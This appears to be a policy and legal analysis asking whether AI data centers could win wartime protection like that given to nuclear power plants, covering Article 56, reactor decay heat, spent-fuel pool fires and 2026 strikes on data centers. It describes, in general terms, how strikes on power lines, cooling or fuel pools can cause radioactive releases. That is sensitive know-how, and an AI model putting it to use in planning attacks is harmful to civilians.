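# Radiation danger as the ground for protecting nuclear plants from attack, and whether AI data centers can be protected without it

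## What an attack on a reactor releases, and how the laws of war treat targets

Nuclear power plants and AI data centers are both large, fixed and costly, and both have come under fire, data centers most visibly in 2026, when strikes hit them in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. The laws of war give nuclear power plants special protection, meaning a legal rule that restricts attacks on an object beyond the ordinary rules and sometimes applies even when the object has a military use. No such rule exists specifically for AI data centers, which are buildings or campuses of specialized chips that train or run AI models. The usual explanation is that bombing a reactor may release radiation that contaminates people far away, including people in countries with no part in the war, while a wrecked data center releases nothing comparable. The question is whether states could still come to regard data centers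 as off limits, or whether such restraint would need another basis, such as the economic damage or strategic dangers an attack creates.

### From a strike to a release

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium and plutonium. The fragments, called fission products, are lighter atoms, and many are unstable and give off radiation as they decay. Fission products build up in the fuel for as long as the reactor runs. *Nuclear Power and War*, published by the Austrian climate ministry (BMK), lists four barriers that keep them in: the solid fuel pellet, the metal cladding around it, the pressure vessel with its cooling pipes, and a containment building of steel-reinforced concrete.

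A missile does not have to pierce all four, because overheated fuel can break them from within. After operators stop the chain reaction, the fission products keep decaying and heating the fuel, and operators cannot switch this decay heat off. It starts at 6 or 7 percent of full power, according to nuclear engineer Touran (2011). The later shares in the table come from *The Key Attributes, Functional Requirements, and Design Features of Resilient Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), and the right-hand column applies them to a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power.

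| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat in a 3,000-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6–7% | 180–210 MW |
| 2 hours | about 1% | about 30 MW |
| 3 days | about 0.4% | about 12 MW |
| 7 days | about 0.3% | about 9 MW |
| 6 months | 0.04–0.05% | 1.2–1.5 MW |

Water has to keep carrying heat out of the core long after shutdown, and in most plants that takes electric pumps. A strike can stop the cooling by breaking pipes or cutting the power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Core Damage* explains that the core is in danger once water drains or boils away from the reactor vessel. Uncovered fuel heats up, and its cladding reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. The cladding then swells and bursts, releasing the more volatile fission products, including iodine and cesium. If the heating continues, the fuel melts. By then the containment building is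 the last barrier, but hydrogen may explode inside it, steam pressure may crack it, or the attack may already have pierced it.

The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, warned of both routes while Israel was bombing Iran. In *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, Grossi (2025) told the Security Council that a direct hit on the operating power plant at Bushehr, or a hit that disabled the only two lines supplying it with electricity, could cause a very high release of radioactive material. In the worst case, he said, authorities would have to evacuate people, shelter them or hand out iodine tablets at distances from a few kilometers to several hundred.

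When a nuclear plant loses outside power, emergency diesel generators run the cooling systems that keep the core from melting. In May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at Barakah, the only nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use diesel power, though radiation levels stayed normal (IAEA, 2026). The generators ran until the reactor's outside supply was restored, which IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi welcomed as an important step for nuclear safety (UN News, 2026).

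How much time operators have to prevent an accident after an attack depends heavily on how recently the reactor ran. Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine had ten outside power lines before Russia's invasion and only one by August 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*. Soon afterwards, that line failed for more than a week. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, estimated in *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026) that even a total loss of power would take about three weeks to cause an accident, because the plant had been shut down for four years. By contrast, the physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote in his 1981 book on radiation in warfare that the core of a pressurized water reactor could melt less than a minute after losing its coolant, as quoted in The Conversation's *The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant is a dirty bomb waiting to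 happen*.

### Spent fuel

Fuel still needs cooling after it leaves the reactor, so operators keep it in pools of water. These pools lack the containment layers that surround a reactor, and at Fukushima, the Japanese plant that melted down in 2011, they held more than 70 percent of the site's radioactivity, according to The Conversation.

American scientists studied what terrorists could do to such a pool after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If an attack stops only the cooling, the water warms, boils and slowly sinks. The National Academies committee that did the work judged that several days of boiling would pass before the fuel lay bare, which would probably leave time to bring in more water. An attack that cracks the pool and drains it is more dangerous. Without water the zirconium cladding can catch fire, and the chemistry in the National Academies' *Spent Fuel Pool Storage* shows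 why such a fire feeds itself:

- in air, Zr + O₂ → ZrO₂, with 12 million joules of heat per kilogram
- in steam, Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂, with 5.8 million joules per kilogram, plus hydrogen

At roughly ten times the boiling point of water, the reaction can sustain itself. It moves along the fuel rod toward the source of air or steam and can then spread to neighboring fuel. The committee found that under some conditions an attack of this kind could release large quantities of radioactive material, but the National Academies kept the details in a classified report. The evidence was incomplete at the time because the experiments behind the computer models had simulated fires inside reactor vessels, not in open pools. The National Academies' *Loss-of-Coolant Events in Spent Fuel Pools* (2016) reviews later American analyses, which confirmed that rearranging the fuel in a pool makes a fire less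 likely, though still possible.

### How far the material travels

Much of the concern about land and food comes from two fission products, iodine-131 and cesium-137. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so only about a thousandth of it remains after 80 days. It collects in the thyroid gland, so authorities hand out stable iodine to block its uptake. Cesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years. Plants absorb it through the same mechanism as potassium (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022), and it passes from plants into animals and people.

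The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, provides the best measurements of how far radioactive material from a reactor can spread. By the same agency's figures, it contaminated about 125,000 square kilometers of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia with radioactive cesium. Two days after the explosion, a worker's shoes set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, 1,100 kilometers away, according to Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster*. The cloud went on to Britain, where rain washed cesium onto upland pasture. British authorities restricted around 9,800 farm holdings with more than four million sheep, and lifted the last controls only in 2012, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* (2018). Some of those farms were in Scotland, which Nuclear Monitor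 puts at 2,300 kilometers from the reactor.

Contamination can be detectable, or high enough for regulators to act on, without causing serious injury. The Food Standards Agency dropped its last controls because the remaining risk was very low. In Bavaria some wild mushrooms still exceed the German sales limit for cesium, but Kabai, Hamer and Steiner (2026), in *Radioaktive Kontamination von Speisepilzen*, calculated that a weekly meal of one popular species, at the highest level measured in it in three years, would add less than a tenth of the average German's yearly dose from natural sources. Chernobyl is good evidence of how far wind and rain can carry a large release. It is much weaker evidence of how large a release a bomb would cause at a modern plant, because it was an accident at a reactor without the containment building that most power reactors have.

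*Radiological spillover* is radioactive material that an attack releases and that reaches people outside the site. It is one form of *collateral hazard*, which is harm to people outside a facility when an attack releases what the facility contains.

The radiation danger from an attack on a nuclear site depends on whether the fuel there has been through a reactor, how much of it there is, and how recently it was in the reactor. The Natanz enrichment plant in Iran, which Israel bombed in June 2025, held uranium in chemical compounds, without the fission products that build up in a working reactor. Grossi reported that the main concern was chemical toxicity. The uranium emits mostly alpha particles, which are dangerous to someone who inhales or swallows the material, but breathing equipment makes the risk manageable. Contamination stayed inside the plant, and the IAEA found no radiological impact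 beyond the site. The heavy-water reactor at Khondab, also hit that month, was still under construction and held no nuclear material, so Grossi expected no radiological consequence from the strike. He was far more worried about the research reactor in Tehran, where an attack could have had severe consequences for large parts of the city.

### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center is physically simpler than a reactor. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, describes a group of buildings full of computers. The computers sit in racks a little over two meters tall. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculation, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the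 chips and transfers their heat to water, and large chillers outside the building expel the heat. Power comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one site that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them.

The largest tracked AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment.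 At that rate, New Carlisle would cost about $46 billion, though the price of its particular chips could change this figure considerably.

An AI data center is about as hard to hide as a power station, since its chillers show up in satellite images. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, call data centers attractive targets because they are large, immobile and expensive, and because they depend on local power and water that an enemy can also hit.

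Reactors and data centers both need constant cooling, but chips stop producing heat when they lose power, while a reactor core keeps producing heat even after its cooling pumps stop. In a data center, the main hazards to people outside are diesel fuel and batteries. A fire in them threatens workers and near neighbors but not neighboring countries, so the collateral hazard is small and local. Outsiders suffer mainly through *service loss*, the harm that follows when a damaged facility stops providing something they depend on.

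### The ordinary rules on targets

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on what an army may attack. It protects civilian objects, which it defines as all objects that are not military objectives. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer on the infrastructure strikes of 2026, explains that an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, however valuable it is.

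Use and purpose matter most for civilian infrastructure. "Use" is what the object does now. A power plant that supplies a military command post qualifies even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. Such a plant is a *dual-use object* because it serves both civilians and armed forces. "Purpose" is what the enemy intends to do with the object. An attacker needs reliable evidence of that intent, and the mere possibility of conversion to military use is not enough. This limit matters for general-purpose computers, which could run almost any program. An object can also lose its military status. For example, a warehouse that stops handling drone parts becomes civilian again if there is no good reason to expect more of them.

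The attacker has to judge each object separately. In Just Security's example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel, only those tanks are targets. But in the majority view, military use of one part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. The United States holds that an object is also a military objective if it sustains the enemy's war effort, which would cover oil exports that pay for the fighting. Most states and commentators reject this, arguing that it would make almost any productive business a target.

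Even if a target passes the test, the rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to count foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power. These include the spread of radiation, so a reactor would have considerable protection even without a special rule. Loss of a service is harder to count as harm. Just Security lists death, injury, illness and damage to civilian objects, and a week without online banking would fit that list only if it led to one of them.

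Both sides must also take *precautions*. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians through its choice of weapons, timing and alternatives, for example by striking a warehouse at night, when fewer people are at work. The defender must, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and move civilians away from military objectives. Parties must also try not to place troops or weapons in or near nuclear plants, except those needed to defend the plant, according to *How humanitarian law applies to armed conflict and nuclear power plants*, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The attacker's duties still apply if the defender ignores its own.

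Article 56 of the Protocol also gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because of the "dangerous forces" they would release if breached.

### Norms and treaty rules

A *norm* is a shared expectation about what states may not do, whether or not it is written into law. A treaty rule has a fixed text and binds the states that joined the treaty. Customary law has no single text but binds states generally, and it develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The three can forbid different things. For example, Additional Protocol I forbids its parties to attack civilian objects in reprisal for an enemy's violations, but the United States disputes that customary law forbids this.

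A norm can also cover more than the related treaty does. Article 56 covers nuclear generating stations but not enrichment plants or research reactors. In June 2026, three weeks after the drone hit Barakah, Grossi told the IAEA board that an attack on any nuclear facility, wherever it is, is "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo." One official's statement does not establish that governments also consider all such attacks unacceptable. Neither would an absence of attacks, since states have no reason to bomb most things. Better evidence is whether other governments condemn an attack when one happens, and whether the attacker denies it, excuses it or defends it as its right.

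## The view that radiation is what protects nuclear plants

On one view, the danger of a radiation release is the only reason nuclear power plants have special protection. The best legal evidence for this view is the treaty rule, because governments made that danger a condition of the protection. Anyone who accepts this view should expect governments to leave AI data centers under the ordinary rules on targets.

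### What Article 56 forbids

The word "namely" limits Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations." In *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Carlson points out that large research reactors, reprocessing plants and stores of spent fuel or high-level waste could also release a great deal of radiation. Only the general rules on targets protect these facilities.

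Article 56 gives the listed installations special protection by forbidding attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack "may cause the release of dangerous forces and consequent severe losses" among civilians. The ordinary rules alone would allow an attack on a nuclear power station that supplies an enemy headquarters, provided the attack passed the proportionality test.

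*Dangerous forces*, by Zeith and Giorgou, two legal advisers at the ICRC, contrasts Article 56 with proportionality, under which a more valuable target can justify more civilian harm. Under Article 56, an attack is unlawful, however much the army would gain, if it may foreseeably cause a release and the release may foreseeably cause severe losses. "May" is a low threshold, and it puts the burden on attackers to establish that a release with severe losses cannot happen. They have to consider the condition of the plant's safety systems, whether it still has outside power, how much radioactive material could escape and how many people live nearby. Losses include illness that appears years later.

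Article 56 protects a nuclear plant only when an attack could cause a dangerous release, so it does not cover a reactor that has never run and has no fission products to release. It also does not forbid putting a plant out of action without a release. Anne Dienelt, in Völkerrechtsblog's *How Are Nuclear Power Plants Protected by Law During War?* (2022), contrasts it with the Protocol's rule on food and water supplies, which prohibits "rendering useless" the protected objects as well as attacking them. She suggests that a covert operation to shut down a reactor and cut the enemy's electricity might be lawful if the core stayed cool. Zeith and Giorgou name the electricity supply as a second reason to worry about attacks on nuclear plants, since the largest ones serve millions of people, but no clause of Article 56 makes the protection depend on what civilians would lose in a power cut.

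The condition also does not mention borders. Severe losses among any civilians are enough, and a burst dam usually drowns people downstream in the same country. Article 56 therefore covers collateral hazard in general, including radiological spillover. The view that hazard explains the rule does not depend on fallout crossing a border.

The remaining paragraphs extend the ban to other military objectives at or near the installation, if attacking them could cause the same release, and prohibit reprisals against the installation. The defender must try to keep military objectives away from it but may set up defenses there, which the attacker must spare as long as they are used only to repel attacks on the installation. Another paragraph urges governments to conclude further agreements to protect such objects. A violation can be a war crime only if the attacker knows that the attack will cause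 excessive civilian harm. Additional Protocol II contains the same ban for civil wars, without any exception.

### The exception for plants that power military operations

In wars between states, a nuclear power station loses its special protection if it provides electricity in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

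All of these conditions must hold at once. Zeith and Giorgou, following the ICRC's official commentary, write that an occasional supply of power is not regular support, and that a supply that makes little difference to operations is not significant. They count support as direct only if it goes to the military operations themselves, which excludes electricity for an arms factory or for a shared grid that the army also uses. Most nuclear plants feed a shared grid, so on this reading the exception would almost never apply to them. It could matter more for a reactor that supplies a single customer, such as a data center.

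Some lawyers read "direct" less strictly. Dienelt assumed in March 2022 that Ukraine's plants were giving the armed forces regular and direct support, because they supplied both soldiers and civilians. She questioned whether the support was significant and whether an attack was the only feasible way to end it. Janakan Muthukumar, in Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), warns that a loose reading would let states use the article to excuse attacks. He would require the attacking state to produce credible evidence about the particular plant, and would not accept the plant's general strategic importance as a reason.

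Even a plant that powers military operations may not be attacked while the attacker has another way to stop the supply, such as issuing a warning with a deadline or cutting the power lines between the plant and the military user. If the special protection lapses, the ordinary rules still apply, and Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine an attack that spreads contamination with the wind and still satisfies proportionality. Carlson considers the result confusing because one paragraph appears to permit an attack that may cause severe civilian losses while another preserves all of the civilians' other legal protections. In practice, the second paragraph probably rules out most of the attacks that the first appears to permit.

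### Why other dangerous sites are missing

The ICRC prepared the first draft of the Protocol, and the experts it consulted disagreed about installations of this kind. Many wanted complete immunity for all of them, but others thought this unworkable because some would serve the war effort. The ICRC compromised by keeping the immunity complete but limiting it to an exhaustive list. Its 1973 draft forbade anyone to attack or destroy dams, dykes and nuclear stations. The ban did not depend on whether an attack risked releasing dangerous forces, and it made no exception for installations that supplied power to the military.

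Governments then negotiated the text between 1974 and 1977. In *Study on Interpreting "Attack" on Protected Objects*, written for the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds, Latsyba and Hryshko count ten amendments from 25 states. Romania proposed to protect installations "such as" dams, dykes and nuclear plants. Belgium and the Netherlands proposed similar wording, but only for cases in which destruction would endanger civilians nearby. Either version could have covered a chemical plant or a refinery. In 1975 a working group instead kept the word "namely", which limited the rule to the installations listed. Carlson writes that negotiators at first meant nuclear power plants only as an example and could not agree on extending the rule to other facilities. The failed amendments fit that account, but the ICRC's draft had limited the rule to the listed installations from the start.

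The short list was supposed to secure a firm rule, but governments softened the rule anyway. They added the condition about a release and the exception for military support, and they dropped the word "destroy." Delegates from Yugoslavia and Sweden had defended a country's freedom to breach its own dams to stop an invader, and several scholars read the final text as leaving that freedom intact. Latsyba and Hryshko argue that it belongs only to a state on its own sovereign territory and not to an occupying army. The danger to civilians was obvious to all the delegates, but governments still kept the options they thought they might need.

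Hazard alone has not been enough to secure special protection. Refineries, oil depots and chemical plants can poison people far from the site. An article on Völkerrechtsblog about the strikes on Tehran cites contaminated rainfall as an example of damage well beyond the explosion. The ICRC recommends that armies apply the rules on dangerous forces to chemical plants and refineries too, but Article 56 does not oblige them to. The most likely reason is the one the skeptical experts gave in the 1970s, that armies need fuel and few governments would promise not to bomb a refinery. This makes the outlook worse for data centers, which may have a refinery's military value without its serious hazard.

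### Customary law and the United States

States that have not joined the Protocol must still follow customary law, which gives weaker protection. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the rule that the ICRC's study derived from state practice. The rule covers the same three kinds of installation and requires parties to take "particular care" if they attack one, to avoid a release and severe civilian losses. Article 56 forbids the attack, whereas Rule 42 assumes that an attack can be lawful once the installation is a military objective. Rule 42 is also based on the hazard to civilians. The study found that governments recognize this risk as unusually high, that many say so in their military manuals, and that some have laws that ban such attacks outright.

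The difference matters because some of the states most likely to attack a nuclear site are outside the Protocol. Carlson counted 174 parties in 2022, and Andorra joined in 2025, according to Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. Carlson notes that a country that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty is much looser than Article 56.

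The United States treats an attack on a nuclear plant mainly as a question of proportionality. Its position comes from the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. *A Case for Military Proportionality* (Sokolski, 2025) quotes the December 2016 edition, in which the Pentagon's lawyers advised that extra precautions "may be appropriate," such as choosing different weapons or waiting for weather that would limit the spread of dangerous material. In Sokolski's reading, the decision to attack was otherwise entirely up to the commander. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), which Sokolski directs, quotes two further passages from the manual. According to one, power stations are generally important enough to qualify as military objectives, and according to the other, customary law does not presume that an object is civilian, a position the Pentagon revised in 2023.

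American practice is more cautious than the legal position. According to Sokolski, Air Force guidance and the Pentagon's classified collateral damage models both discourage strikes on sites that could release dangerous forces. But an internal policy is easier to set aside than a treaty. In 2017 an American special operations unit bombed a large Syrian dam that was on a no-strike list, and bypassed the usual high-level approval by treating the attack as an emergency.

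The gap with America's allies can also have military consequences. In a 2022 war game, players representing NATO members that had ratified the Protocol saw Russian attacks on allied reactors as war crimes and wanted a strong response. The American players did not, and the disagreement delayed operations. This was only a game, but governments' real statements that year showed a similar difference. European and British ministers called Russia's strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure and the Zaporizhzhia plant war crimes, while Washington took no position.

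### Bodily harm and dread

Research on political campaigns and on the perception of risk suggests why radiation might lead to a rule where other harms do not. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They concluded that campaigns do best on issues of unequal legal opportunity and of bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear causal chain shows who is responsible for the harm. Activists managed to hold the World Bank responsible for the damage from projects it had funded directly. They had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger, because the chain from its policies to hunger is longer and harder to see.

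A reactor strike fits this pattern well in the first days, when radioactive material escapes and people downwind fall ill or have to leave their homes. A data center strike fits it badly, because the harm depends on several later steps, and someone might have prevented it at each one. For example, if a hospital loses its records system and a patient misses treatment, that harm also depends on a cloud contract, a backup that failed and the decisions of hospital staff.

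The pattern fits even reactors only partly. Doctors can seldom trace a cancer that appears fifteen years later to one exposure, so for much of the expected harm the causal chain is neither short nor clear. Article 56 also came from negotiations among governments on a text by Red Cross lawyers, rather than from the kind of activist campaign that Keck and Sikkink studied. Their theory therefore explains why the rule appeals to people better than it explains how the rule came about.

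The psychologist Paul Slovic's work helps explain why people fear cancers that appear long after exposure to radiation. *Perception of Risk* (1987) compared how laypeople and experts in the United States ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. But experts ranked medical X-rays seventh and the League members ranked them twenty-second, so fear of radiation alone does not explain the public's view of nuclear power. Slovic found that two groups of qualities accounted for much of the difference in how people saw risks. People dread risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they affect. They are also wary of risks that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Radiation cancers take a long time to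 appear, which makes them hard to blame on anyone but also more frightening.

Slovic added that the consequences of an accident depend partly on what people take it to signal. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, and scientists expected few if any cancers from it, but it brought enormous regulatory burdens and public opposition for the nuclear industry. A government that released even a little radiation by bombing a plant could expect a reaction far out of proportion to the medical harm. Losing a cloud service has few of the qualities that Slovic identified. Many people fear what AI may do while it is running, but a strike on a data center switches it off.

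### The inference for data centers

The argument against a norm that protects data centers then goes as follows:

1. Governments give up the right to attack a type of installation that helps the enemy fight only if an attack on it may release something that causes severe harm to civilians outside.
2. An attack on an AI data center releases nothing that would cause severe harm beyond its near neighbors.
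3. Governments will therefore not give up the right to attack AI data centers that help the enemy fight.

The conclusion applies only to data centers that are military objectives, because the ordinary rules already forbid attacks on the others. The second premise is true of existing data centers, whose main hazards are diesel fuel and batteries, though a reactor next door would complicate it. The most doubtful part of the argument is the "only if" in the first premise.

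Other kinds of special protection already cast doubt on that premise. As Dienelt notes, the law protects some objects, such as hospitals and cultural monuments, for their importance and others for their danger. Drinking water is a stronger counterexample than monuments, because a defender of the premise could say that armies gain little from bombing a cathedral and that governments therefore gave up little by protecting it. Soldiers need water as well as civilians, yet the Protocol restricts attacks on waterworks because people would go thirsty, even if the attack would release nothing dangerous. Hazard could therefore at most be the only ground for protecting installations that are not essential to survival.

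### What the Security Council and the IAEA objected to

Governments' responses to attacks on nuclear sites are a harder test of the premise. In June 1981 the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that had not yet started up. Resolution 487 does not mention radiation, although one would expect governments to complain about radiation if it were the only reason to spare such sites.

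The Council objected that Israel had violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and endangered peace in the region. It called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards, the inspections that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. It noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted these inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty. It also affirmed the right of Iraq and all other states, especially developing countries, to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

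The silence on radiation is easy to explain, because the unused reactor had no fission products to spread. The case therefore shows what objections governments will raise to an attack on a nuclear site when there is no such hazard. Some of these objections would apply to any building, since a country that bombs a foreign steelworks without justification also violates the Charter. The objection about safeguards is more specific. The reactor was bombed even though Iraq had opened it to inspectors, which gave other governments less reason to accept inspections. No international agency inspects AI data centers as the IAEA inspects reactors, so for now this objection would not apply to an attack on a data center.

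The IAEA's member states went further at their 1985 General Conference, declaring that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat of one, violates the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's Statute. In the 1990 resolution, which Carlson quotes, they put radiation first. They warned that an attack could cause radioactive releases "with grave consequences within and beyond the boundaries" of the country attacked, and called for an international agreement to prohibit attacks on installations where this could happen. But they also objected that attacks could hold back the development of nuclear energy, and described the safeguards system as a reliable way to verify peaceful use.

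The scope of these statements does not match the hazard either. The 1985 declaration covers only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes," which excludes a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, even though it can release as much radiation as one that makes electricity. A 2009 General Conference decision concerns attacks against nuclear installations "during operation or under construction," although a half-built plant has no radioactive fuel to release. In 2022, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty drafted a final document that listed political and economic dangers alongside those to health and the environment. They did not adopt it because they could not agree on the wording about Zaporizhzhia.

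The 1996 Pelindaba Treaty, which created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa, and a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan also protect nuclear sites, even where an attack would pose no danger of releasing radiation. In the 1980s, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva discussed a worldwide ban on such attacks. One suggestion was to protect only facilities under IAEA inspection, which would have made protection depend on a country's openness about its nuclear program. The talks produced draft provisions but no treaty.

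Radiation is clearly not the only reason governments have given for sparing nuclear sites. But the evidence against the premise that radiation is what protects nuclear plants is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Resolution 487 and the IAEA declarations deal largely with whether a country may use force in the first place, and the General Conference cannot bind governments as a treaty does. Article 56 governs armies already at war, and the danger of a release is the only ground for protection in its text. The Pelindaba Treaty and the India–Pakistan agreement are binding and do not require a danger of release, but everything they protect is nuclear, so fear of radiation may still have persuaded governments to sign.

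### Disabling a plant without a release

Sokolski argues in the journal of the US Army War College that armies can now disable a nuclear plant without releasing radioactive material. If he is right, a protection that depends on the danger of radiation loses much of its force.

Sokolski gives military as well as legal reasons for avoiding a release. Contamination hampers the attacker's own operations, and mass evacuations slow troop movements. He cites studies in which a strike on a spent fuel pool leaves 30,000 to 100,000 square kilometers uninhabitable. During the Vietnam War, only half of unguided bombs landed within about a tenth of a mile of the target, so an air force could only obliterate a plant or miss it. Precision weapons typically land within meters, so an army can now target the transformers, the power lines, the cooling water supply or the other power stations that keep the grid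 stable. Sokolski says Russia used strikes of this kind to force Zaporizhzhia to shut down without a release, and kept open the possibility of restarting the plant for its own use.

By this argument, a transformer yard at a nuclear plant has roughly the same standing as a data center. Both are useful to the enemy and expensive to replace, and destroying either one releases nothing dangerous by itself.

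Muthukumar does not mention Sokolski, but his article contains a reply. A reactor depends on electricity, water and rested staff, and the danger grows as it loses them one after another, even if no missile hits the core. He would therefore apply a strong presumption against attacking an operating plant's cooling systems, containment, emergency power or outside power connections, or the most dangerous fuel pools. An attacker would have to document before the strike how it could lead to a release, and could not defend itself afterwards by pointing out that no release occurred. He agrees with Sokolski on one point, that the law should favor a temporary or reversible measure where it would achieve the same military effect at much lower risk.

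The reply is persuasive for plants that are running or have recently shut down. Grossi warned that losing just two power lines at Bushehr could lead to a very high release of radioactivity. Zaporizhzhia is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere, because after four years of shutdown its operators have weeks to respond. Sokolski's own description of Russia's strategy also weakens his argument. He writes that the strikes work because irradiated fuel needs constant cooling, and that one of their purposes is to make the threat of a later release more believable. An army that attacks in this way still depends on the danger of radiation, because it relies on the operators' fear of an accident to make them shut the plant down.

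Carlson instead argues that even if an attack melted the core but the containment held and no radiation escaped, destroying a major source of civilian electricity would make the attack disproportionate. This goes further than the current rule supports, because lost electricity counts only through the deaths, injuries and damage it causes. Those could be severe in a winter war, but they would be just as severe if the power station burned gas. The same reasoning would also cover a data center if enough people were harmed when it shut down.

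## The case for protection on economic and civilian-dependence grounds

Hospitals, banks and telephone networks depend on data centers, so destroying one can harm people far away even though no dangerous material escapes. The case for protection is that the loss of these services can give governments a reason not to attack, as radiation does at a reactor. Lawyers and humanitarian organizations turned to the question after Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards.

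### Who makes the case

The Lebanese digital rights organization SMEX goes furthest, arguing that data centers should never be lawful targets. It points out that a hospital without its patient records may give the wrong drug or miss an operation, and its director, Mohamad Najem, ranks data centers with the electric grid and sewage systems. The comparison with the grid offers limited support for SMEX's position, because armies often attack electric grids and the law sometimes allows it.

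*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament institute (UNIDIR), asks for less. It warns that strikes on data centers with both military and civilian customers can cause cascading failures in civilian life. It calls for governments and technology companies to agree in advance who must assess the risks and who must protect the buildings. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have also started work on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply AI to armed forces.

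Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, asks armed forces to keep their computing separate from civilian computing as far as feasible. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) contains the same advice. Buzatu also proposes talks among governments, armed forces, companies and civil society, modeled on the Montreux Document, a 2008 text that explains how existing law applies to private military companies. In July 2026 an ICRC legal adviser urged governments to find practical ways to protect civilian data centers, according to the ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). She was speaking at a UN forum that continues earlier work on voluntary norms for critical infrastructure. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls instead for an American policy that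 deters attacks on data as well as on life and health.

Apart from SMEX's position, these are mostly proposals for making the ordinary rules work better, and separation would not give data centers any special protection. If an army moved its work into its own buildings, the remaining data centers would be ordinary civilian objects, which nobody may attack anyway. The army's work would lose whatever protection it had gained from sharing buildings with civilian customers. Some separation already exists. Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers, in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, for the Pentagon, according to The Intercept (2026). Google, by contrast, said the Pentagon uses both isolated networks and Google's general public cloud.

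The case is also stronger for general cloud computing than for AI. A campus that only trains new models provides no service that patients or bank customers would immediately miss, although one that runs models already in use may. AI and other cloud computing can share a site. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centers that housed three of the Russian internet company Yandex's AI supercomputers as well as the servers behind its taxi apps and digital wallets, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University.

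### Things the law protects without a collateral hazard

The rules that protect hospitals, water supplies and historic monuments apply whether or not an attack would endanger the surrounding area, but each has conditions that a data center would have to meet.

| Protected object | Reason for protection | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian hospitals (Fourth Geneva Convention, 1949) | They care for the sick and wounded | Someone uses the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties, and ignores a warning |
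| Objects indispensable to survival (Article 54 of Additional Protocol I) | Civilians need them to eat and drink | Only enemy forces live on them, or they directly support military action; in the second case, an attack still must not be expected to starve civilians or force them to move |
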